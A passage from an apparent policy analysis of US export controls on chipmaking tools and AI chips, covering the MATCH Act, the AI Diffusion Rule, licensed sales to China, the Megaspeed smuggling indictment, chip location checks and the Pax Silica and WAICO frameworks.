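ABC News reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, replies that the act is "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because of the rules and agreements already in place. Past experience partly supports him. Japan's list took effect about six months after the January 2023 understanding, and the Dutch list after about seven. Both would have met a 240-day deadline, but not a 150-day one. The Netherlands has since extended its list without any such law.

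The act could also make agreement harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' April text does not allow the Commerce Secretary to use the extension to accept weaker allied controls. If the Dutch offered to stop selling immersion machines to China but wanted to keep servicing the old ones without a licence, the offer would not satisfy the text, even if American negotiators thought it a good bargain. The text also offers allies nothing in return. Officials would assess what incentives might persuade them, but there is no money for companies that lose sales.

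### The Dutch campaign and the wider response

The Dutch government has lobbied against the act since at least June, when trade minister Sjoerdsma met US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington (Dutch IT Channel, *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*). NL Times reported that this was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time and that Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated afterwards (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government, and some wanted the EU to protect European companies (快科技, 2026, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*).

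In December Sjoerdsma went straight from a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates, possibly cutting it short, to two days of talks in Washington. The day before the talks began, the defence bill was published with the act in it. The campaign may have contributed to the softening that McGuire described, but it had not kept the act out of the bill.

Jetten has the backing of other European countries, according to ABC News, and argues that Europeans must be able to decide their own economic future. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, IO+ reports. Neither statement commits anyone to act if the bill passes. The EU could in principle invoke its Blocking Statute, but that would leave ASML caught between two sets of penalties.

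Japan's official position is less clear, although the act could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Japan's interests also differ from those of the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron has been selling to Chinese companies that its American rivals had largely stopped supplying. The act would end that advantage but would not put Tokyo Electron at a disadvantage, since its rivals would face the same restrictions. Japan also has reason to want to keep the final decision on its exports, which it could do by matching the American rules before the deadline.

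### Whether allies and their companies would comply

The Dutch government would have three options. It could match the US controls to keep its own ministry in charge of licences. It could refuse and let the US controls apply to ASML directly. Or it could order ASML to ignore them, as France and Britain ordered their companies to do in the 1982 pipeline dispute.

The last option is very risky for a company that needs light sources from California. If the Dutch government merely refused to match the controls, ASML would probably obey American law anyway, and China would lose access to the same machines. The act therefore depends little on allied governments' agreement, as long as their companies cannot do without American technology. Matching the controls would probably be the Dutch government's least bad choice, however strongly it objected beforehand.

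American officials would rely on their Dutch and Japanese counterparts to check end users, inspect companies and share information about front companies. A government acting under threat could adopt every required rule and do little of this work. The House text makes lax licensing grounds for restoring US controls, but it has no comparable way to make another country's inspectors diligent. Some allies might also delay because complying would expose them to Chinese retaliation.

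### How long Chinese machines would run without servicing

China already has a large stock of foreign machines, so the act's effect over the next few years depends heavily on what happens when outside support ends. At first, chipmakers would use up their spare parts, repair what they could and take parts from broken machines to fix others.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country has 100 immersion machines, and that each year 30% of those still running need a part that only the manufacturer has supplied. Without repairs, all of these stop for good. If engineers can strip one broken machine to repair two others, only a third of them stop. If local companies can also supply two-thirds of the missing parts, the losses are smaller still:

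| Machines still running | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 70 | 49 | 34 |
| Parts from broken machines | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Local parts as well | 97 | 93 | 90 |

The same ban could thus remove two-thirds of the machines in three years or only a tenth of them. The actual failure rates and the quality of Chinese replacement parts are not public.

There is some evidence that Chinese plants can cope with limits on servicing. SMIC has built a large capacity for making advanced chips, even though American toolmakers have needed licences to support advanced Chinese plants since October 2022. Licensed help and stockpiled parts may explain some of this, but SMIC's own engineers have presumably learned to maintain many American tools. Trained people can also change employers, and Reuters reported that former ASML engineers helped to build the prototype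 EUV machine in Shenzhen. The act counts training and advice as servicing, but it cannot remove knowledge that local engineers already have.

Lithography machines will be harder to maintain than etching or deposition machines, because a local workshop can copy a pump or a seal much more easily than a lens or a laser. As a lithography machine wears out, production of advanced chips also declines first, because multiple patterning depends on precise alignment. A misaligned machine may still print car chips well enough but produce too few working AI chips. Counting the machines still running would therefore understate the damage to China's output of AI compute.

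Eight months' notice before the deadline would lessen the impact by giving Chinese chipmakers time to buy spare parts, as they bought machines before earlier controls. The House text mentions the danger of stockpiling only in its rules for extending the deadline. Even so, ending servicing would probably reduce Chinese output sooner than a ban on new machines. The two measures would also reinforce each other, because a chipmaker that cannot buy a new machine has more reason to avoid stripping an old one for parts.

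### What ASML and the alliance could lose

After the bill was announced, the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that it could threaten €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, according to ABC News. That is 15–21% of the company's total sales in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a later estimate of up to $9 billion. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year, so $9 billion would equal all its Chinese sales only if total sales reached about €41 billion. Both figures are best read as upper limits, because ASML could probably keep selling some simpler machines to ordinary chip plants unless American officials listed those machines too.

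ASML could also replace much of the revenue from lost Chinese orders, since Morningstar thinks demand is strong enough for it to sell most of the machines elsewhere. This is plausible while chipmakers outside China are short of capacity, but less so in a downturn. Servicing revenue would be harder to replace, because it depends on machines already installed in China.

ASML argues that a forced cut-off would speed up Chinese toolmaking and so defeat its purpose, 快科技 reports. A ban would push more Chinese chipmakers to try the new Shanghai immersion machines, but the act's restrictions on parts for Chinese toolmakers would make those machines harder to build. Which effect would be larger depends mainly on how many foreign parts the machines contain.

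The damage to relations is harder to quantify and could last longer. Sjoerdsma and Jetten object chiefly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export, and that objection would remain even if ASML found other buyers for every machine. The United States will need Dutch help again, for instance when the next generation of tools requires new rules. Threats could make the Dutch slower and less willing to help, and give European companies another reason to design their products without American parts where they can.

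Whether the gain is worth this depends on how soon China can replace ASML. If Chinese immersion machines remain few and poor until the mid-2030s, stopping sales and servicing could hold back China's production of AI chips for most of the act's five years. If the Shanghai company reaches useful volumes by 2028, the United States would have forced its allies to comply for a delay of a year or two. Since the gain would come mostly from lithography in either case, a narrower act could leave out the etching and deposition tools that China can nearly replace, which would spare Japan much of the cost. The Netherlands would still bear the cost, because ASML's immersion machines are the main thing the act would deny China.

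## Who may buy advanced AI chips

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the foreign direct product rule brings the ones made in Taiwan under US law. The United States can therefore restrict chip sales without persuading the Netherlands or Japan. Since January 2025 it has used this power to ration advanced chips among countries, and it has changed the terms several times.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

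A week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It is probably the most detailed plan for rationing AI compute that any government has published. It would have required a US licence for advanced AI chips going to almost any country, with terms that depended on the country's tier:

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
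|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partner states, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No limit for companies based in these countries |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE | Licences up to a national cap |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo | Presumption of refusal |

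A company could exceed the national cap if BIS approved it as a validated end user, a status Samsung and SK Hynix then held for their Chinese plants. The company had to meet US government standards for cyber and physical security at its data centres and report regularly on its chips. Once approved, a company based in a second-tier country could install up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in an approved country by the end of 2027.

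Companies based in the first tier could get one approval for the whole world, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A hyperscaler with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the basic allowance for all other buyers there combined. The rule would have made it easier for many countries to rent compute from an American company than to own it.

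### What the national cap allowed

BIS rates chips by total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million units for 2025 to 2027 combined:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

That is about 0.3% of Stanford HAI's total for the world. Elon Musk's xAI put twice as many H100s in a single data centre in 2024. Newer chips would have reached the cap sooner. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of 54,000, so the cap would have covered only about 14,600 of them.

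A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. The limits would therefore hardly have affected universities or hospitals, but they would have prevented most countries from building a large AI data centre without an approved company.

### The split in the EU and the end of the rule

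The rule put ten EU members in the first tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It put the other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and the Baltic states, in the second. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but a company sending advanced chips from Germany to Poland would have needed American permission. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that buys many of its weapons from the United States, complained that it had done nothing to deserve the lower tier.

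The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had campaigned against it.

Rescinding the rule removed the formula for rationing chips, but the US government kept much of its power to ration them. Regulations from October 2023 still required licences for sales to about 40 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These governments now had neither a published cap nor a published entitlement.

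### Deals with the Gulf states

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, the UAE and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American hyperscalers would occupy part of it. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. If all were B300s, a year's supply would equal about 1.7 million H100s, or 34 times the three-year cap under the Diffusion Rule. In return, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

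The first licences for the two state-backed companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By BIS's measure, 35,000 B300s, which are Blackwell chips, perform like about 119,000 H100s, so each company could buy more than twice the basic allowance the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country. However, G42 and Humain could have applied for the rule's higher company limits, and the security conditions resemble those the rule set for validated end users.

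The two approaches differ mainly in how a buyer gets its chips. Under the rule, a company in Kenya or Chile could have looked up its country's allowance. Under a bilateral deal, the amount depends on what the buyer's government can offer, and few governments can offer as much money and electricity as the UAE. Bargaining lets Washington obtain investment and security promises that it could not get through a general rule. It also leaves the buyer exposed if the next administration wants different terms.

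### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications. Packages the government selects can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees, but still need any export licences the law requires.

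The program gives Washington a form of control that does not require refusing sales to anyone. A ministry that buys an American package trains its staff on American software and stores its data in an American cloud, so changing suppliers later takes time and money. Its government also has good reason to worry about what would happen if Washington withdrew its consent.

### Licensed sales to China

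The terms for China have changed the most. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits on sales there. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration announced a ban on the chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision a few months later. In December 2025 it also agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rating, which is nearly seven times the H20's 2,368.

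BIS published the conditions in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of refusal for these chips with case-by-case review, and capped shipments of each chip to China at half its US sales. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers have procedures to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. The government also takes 25% of the chips' value. It collects this as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

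Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent was to get 150,000 of them, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military, as Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports.

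If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would match Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's total AI compute output for 2026 and add over 40% to the roughly two million H100 equivalents in China at the end of 2025. Khawam finds that the most the January rule allows, nearly 900,000 chips, would provide about twice as much compute as Chinese factories would make in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher, so the true ratio may be closer to one. Either way, full delivery would undo much of what the controls on chipmaking tools achieve.

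Far fewer chips have arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing caused much of the delay. It had told companies not to buy the H20, and it told them to pause H200 orders too. In July it agreed to let them buy H200s, but required each company to say how many it wanted and why, and the total may be under 200,000 (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

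By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their combined total is about 2% of the number the United States had approved by May. Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Chinese companies can still train models on chips in foreign data centres, so estimates of compute located in China would miss some of what these companies gain from the sales.

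### The case for selling widely

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when it approved H200 sales to China, argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Like other critics of strict controls, he thought these helped Chinese chipmakers. In this view, sales help pay for American research and give Washington leverage by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

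The administration's AI Action Plan applies similar reasoning to partner states. It calls for exporting American AI to every country willing to join an American-led alliance and warns that countries the United States does not supply will turn to its rivals. Once local companies have built their software around Huawei's chips, American suppliers will struggle to win them back.

China's behaviour partly supports Sacks. Beijing has reportedly limited H200 purchases and made companies buy Chinese chips alongside them, which it would have little reason to do if imports did not threaten its chipmakers. But those limits also prevent the dependence that Sacks wants to create. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". James thinks the H200 came too late, because Chinese chips had already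 taken much of the market.

The warning about partner states is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of the present. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so it has few chips to offer the Gulf or Southeast Asia in 2026. It may have many more by 2030, and a government planning a data centre now will consider who can supply replacement chips.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that China is short of chips and that selling it more would relieve the shortage. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage the "central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Alibaba's leading AI scientist said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, and gave lack of compute as the main reason. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said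 Beijing let in the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while continuing to pursue self-sufficiency.

McGuire also argues that no set of conditions would make sales safe, because a policy cannot be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He wants to stop all AI chip exports to China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubt that anyone can verify the January certifications, since a buyer can move a chip once it is in China.

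Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam notes that both sides have commercial interests, since chipmakers profit from these sales and American AI developers compete with the companies that would use the chips. Amodei's comparison is inexact, because even one nuclear weapon is dangerous, whereas the effect of AI chips depends heavily on how many a country has. Twenty thousand H200s add about 1% to China's compute. The approvals matter much more than the deliveries so far, because Beijing could let in the rest of the approved chips.

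Shortages strengthen the case for restriction in the short run. While packaging and memory limit Nvidia's output, a chip sold to a Chinese customer may be one that an American or European customer does not get. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers first. The Senate passed it in 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The January rule adopted part of the idea by requiring that American supply be protected.

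### Megaspeed and diversion through partner states

Generous terms for partner states work only if the chips stay there. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment which alleges that servers with Nvidia chips went to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the defendants are:

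- Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly arranged the shipments and used his own companies to hide whom the servers were for
- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, an American citizen who co-founded the server maker Super Micro
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Taiwanese citizen and former sales manager at the same company.

Liaw is awaiting trial, and the other two are fugitives. No court has ruled on the allegations. Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

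The alleged method shows how hard inspection is. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the conspirators are said to have shown American inspectors replicas after the real servers had left for China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, but that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". A chipmaker sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company or a dealer, and each further sale makes it harder to know where the chips are.

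The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* values the scheme at $2.5 billion, which would buy at most about 62,500 chips at $40,000 each. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) mentions more than 1,000 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is only a little over 8,000 chips, so the two figures probably cover different parts of the case. Even 62,500 chips is well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If that estimate is roughly right, most smuggling has not led to any known prosecution.

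### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the AI chips they sell abroad. The best-known technical proposal uses the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

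greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. A replica server would fail the test because it would not have the key.

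A slow response to the location test may only mean a congested network, and a chip that stops responding could be broken, disconnected or in China. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centre, although they could use the missing responses to decide which one to visit. A skilled attacker might also extract the key. Tracking could make American chips less attractive to buyers too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals for tracking, and buyers in partner states may have similar worries.

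A location check also does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia over the internet, and export controls have mostly not covered such rentals. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. This could affect more compute than tracking would, since renting is easier and cheaper than smuggling. But cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really are, and a Chinese company can use a front company to rent chips as well as to buy them.

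### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the president's freedom to change the terms for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would ban the sale of any chip more powerful than the H200 to China and other adversaries. The ban would also cover new chips that perform about as well as the H200, to stop Nvidia from designing another product just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

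For the H200, the government would have had to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could have blocked the sale by passing a joint resolution. This procedure comes from arms export law. It gives Congress little power to stop a sale, because the president can veto the resolution. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales this way since the 1970s, none of them successful. The main effect would have been to make each sale public before it happened. The January version would also have cancelled existing licences.

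The act became milder as it moved through Congress. In July its ban on the most advanced chips shrank from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). In his summary of the December text, published in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), Banks describes the ban as writing Trump's policy into law. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that sales would not reduce American supply, break rules on end users or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. The department could no longer give blanket approvals. The summary does not mention the 30-day wait or the cancellation of existing licences.

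Both acts are in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act and, like it, are not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the acts gained support after revelations of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation.

If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales would last until about June 2028. It would stop him from offering these chips to Beijing in trade talks, as he did with less powerful ones, but it would not reduce current licensed sales, because his administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. H200 sales could continue under closer supervision, and their volume would still depend largely on how many chips Beijing lets in.

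## Pax Silica, China's rival framework and countries that hedge

American export rules bind companies whether or not their governments agree with them. Since December 2025 the US State Department has also been building a voluntary group of governments, Pax Silica, to secure AI supply chains. China founded a competing organisation in July 2026. Some countries hedge by keeping technology ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. In August American officials drafted a letter telling 35 governments to choose a side.

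### What kind of group Pax Silica is

In an export-control arrangement, such as CoCom or Wassenaar, governments agree on which goods to restrict. Members of a supply-chain partnership help one another make or obtain goods, for example through joint investment or faster customs checks, but need not refuse sales to anyone. Members of an alliance promise to help one another, usually against a military attack.

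Unlike CoCom or NATO, Pax Silica does not oblige a government to do anything in particular after joining. A CoCom member had to give up a sensitive sale if any other member vetoed it, and a NATO member has to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all.

Pax Silica is a supply-chain partnership whose members have no duty to share their rare earths with a member that China cuts off. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, therefore goes too far in calling it an alliance. The partnership is not yet an export-control arrangement either, although *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework encourages members to coordinate their controls.

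### What members promise and receive

The founding text, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about a page long and uses noncommittal verbs such as "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend". On export controls, signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own control list and licences. They also "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners, but none promises a quantity of chips or a quicker licence.

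The declaration sets up no secretariat, voting procedure or penalty. Singapore's digital ministry calls it non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The European Commission has confirmed that it has no legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a stricter version, perhaps an earlier draft. In it, signatories would coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" and build only data centres that those countries or entities do not control. That pledge would have been awkward for any member with Huawei equipment in its networks. The Australian text does not contain the phrase "countries or entities of concern" or the word "only".

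Most of the practical benefits are still plans. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) describes several that American officials presented at a summit in Washington in June. Pax Pass would verify cargo, use AI to assess its risk and clear trusted shipments in advance, starting in Panama. A "Foundry School" at Stanford University would develop courses in advanced manufacturing. The Philippines would host the first of a network of industrial zones, but the project has become a political problem for its government. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against the proposed zone, which would cover about 3,000 football fields.

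The sums are small for this industry. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, roughly the price of one EUV machine. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for the cargo system and gave companies eight days in August to apply. The public listing put total funding at $0, which may be a clerical error, and as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a recipient.

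Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America thought Pax Silica needed something more tangible by its first anniversary on 12 December 2026, such as investments, contracts to buy minerals or money from Congress (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

### From seven signatories to 25

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch. The Netherlands and the UAE took part without signing. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended as observers, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*.

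Seven more countries joined before the June summit: Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE. Ten more signatories joined at the summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. That brought the total to 24, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. By August there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

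The new members that matter most for AI compute are the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's optics. Kazakhstan and Chile have minerals that the industry needs. The Dutch government signed the same month its trade minister lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act, so membership did not settle the dispute over who controls ASML's exports.

The EU's signature caused an argument about technological sovereignty, the ability to obtain and run critical technology without another state's consent. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to that goal. French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. A non-binding declaration can hardly do that, since it takes no legal power away from the EU or its members. The EU's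 signature also gives Washington less than it might suggest, because export licensing in the EU is national. For lithography, the Dutch signature matters more than the Commission's.

The June summit also produced a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". His remark describes the administration's view of domestic regulation better than it describes its chip policy.

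### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed to treat protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared responsibility.

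Sensitive technology includes software, materials and know-how, along with the parts and methods needed to produce them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems, communications and digital platforms. The declaration addresses economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers without naming China.

The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
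- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience.

The technology security group could bring Pax Silica closer to export control. Members could tell one another which sales they had refused, as they did at CoCom's meetings, and share information about front companies. The officials who issue licences would need to attend. So far the signatories have no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out.

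The signatories include the home countries of the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory and of etching and deposition tools, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but it is unclear whether they did. Some EU members worried that the American proposals were too broad and could limit their freedom to set their own technology rules, 凤凰网 reports.

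### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's framework is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and a dozen Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan are among the Asian members.

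WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes its founding agreement as a treaty. According to the summary in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Members agree to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to work through "extensive consultation". The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

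| | Date | Signatories | Form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7, rising to 25 by August 2026 | Political statement | Supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Political statement | Growth and light regulation |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29 | Treaty | Cooperation and global governance |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Declaration without binding export limits | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

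Xinhua's description of WAICO membership mentions no chips, loans or data centres, and no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. Apart from China, none of the founders named above makes advanced AI chips or lithography machines, so WAICO adds little to China's own compute, though it may help Chinese companies find customers.

Chinese models are easier to supply. A government can run open-weight ones on American chips from Nvidia. Membership of either framework is a weak indicator of which combination of chips and models a country uses.

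### The draft letter of August 2026

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese frameworks. The draft reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Stanciuc notes that the draft never mentions China by name.

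The argument has little support in what governments had signed. Pax Silica had 25 signatories in August, so at least ten of the 35 addressees had not signed the declaration that supposedly committed them. The declaration also contained no rule against signatories joining other organisations.

It is not publicly known whether Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Reports of the San Francisco Declaration three months later do not mention a ban on dual membership.

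### Countries that test the idea of a bloc

A bloc is a group of states that coordinate their technology rules, either by treaty, as in the EU, or more loosely. Pax Silica has the membership of a loose bloc, but its members have coordinated little so far and its boundaries are unclear.

**Kazakhstan** joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. In August it was the only country known to belong to both, and Reuters reported that its decision had alarmed Washington. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, which both belong to WAICO, and has long tried to stay on good terms with all the major powers. It makes no AI chips or chipmaking tools, so its dual membership does little direct harm to export controls. But it has minerals that the United States wants to buy from someone other than China, and expelling it from Pax Silica would work against that aim.

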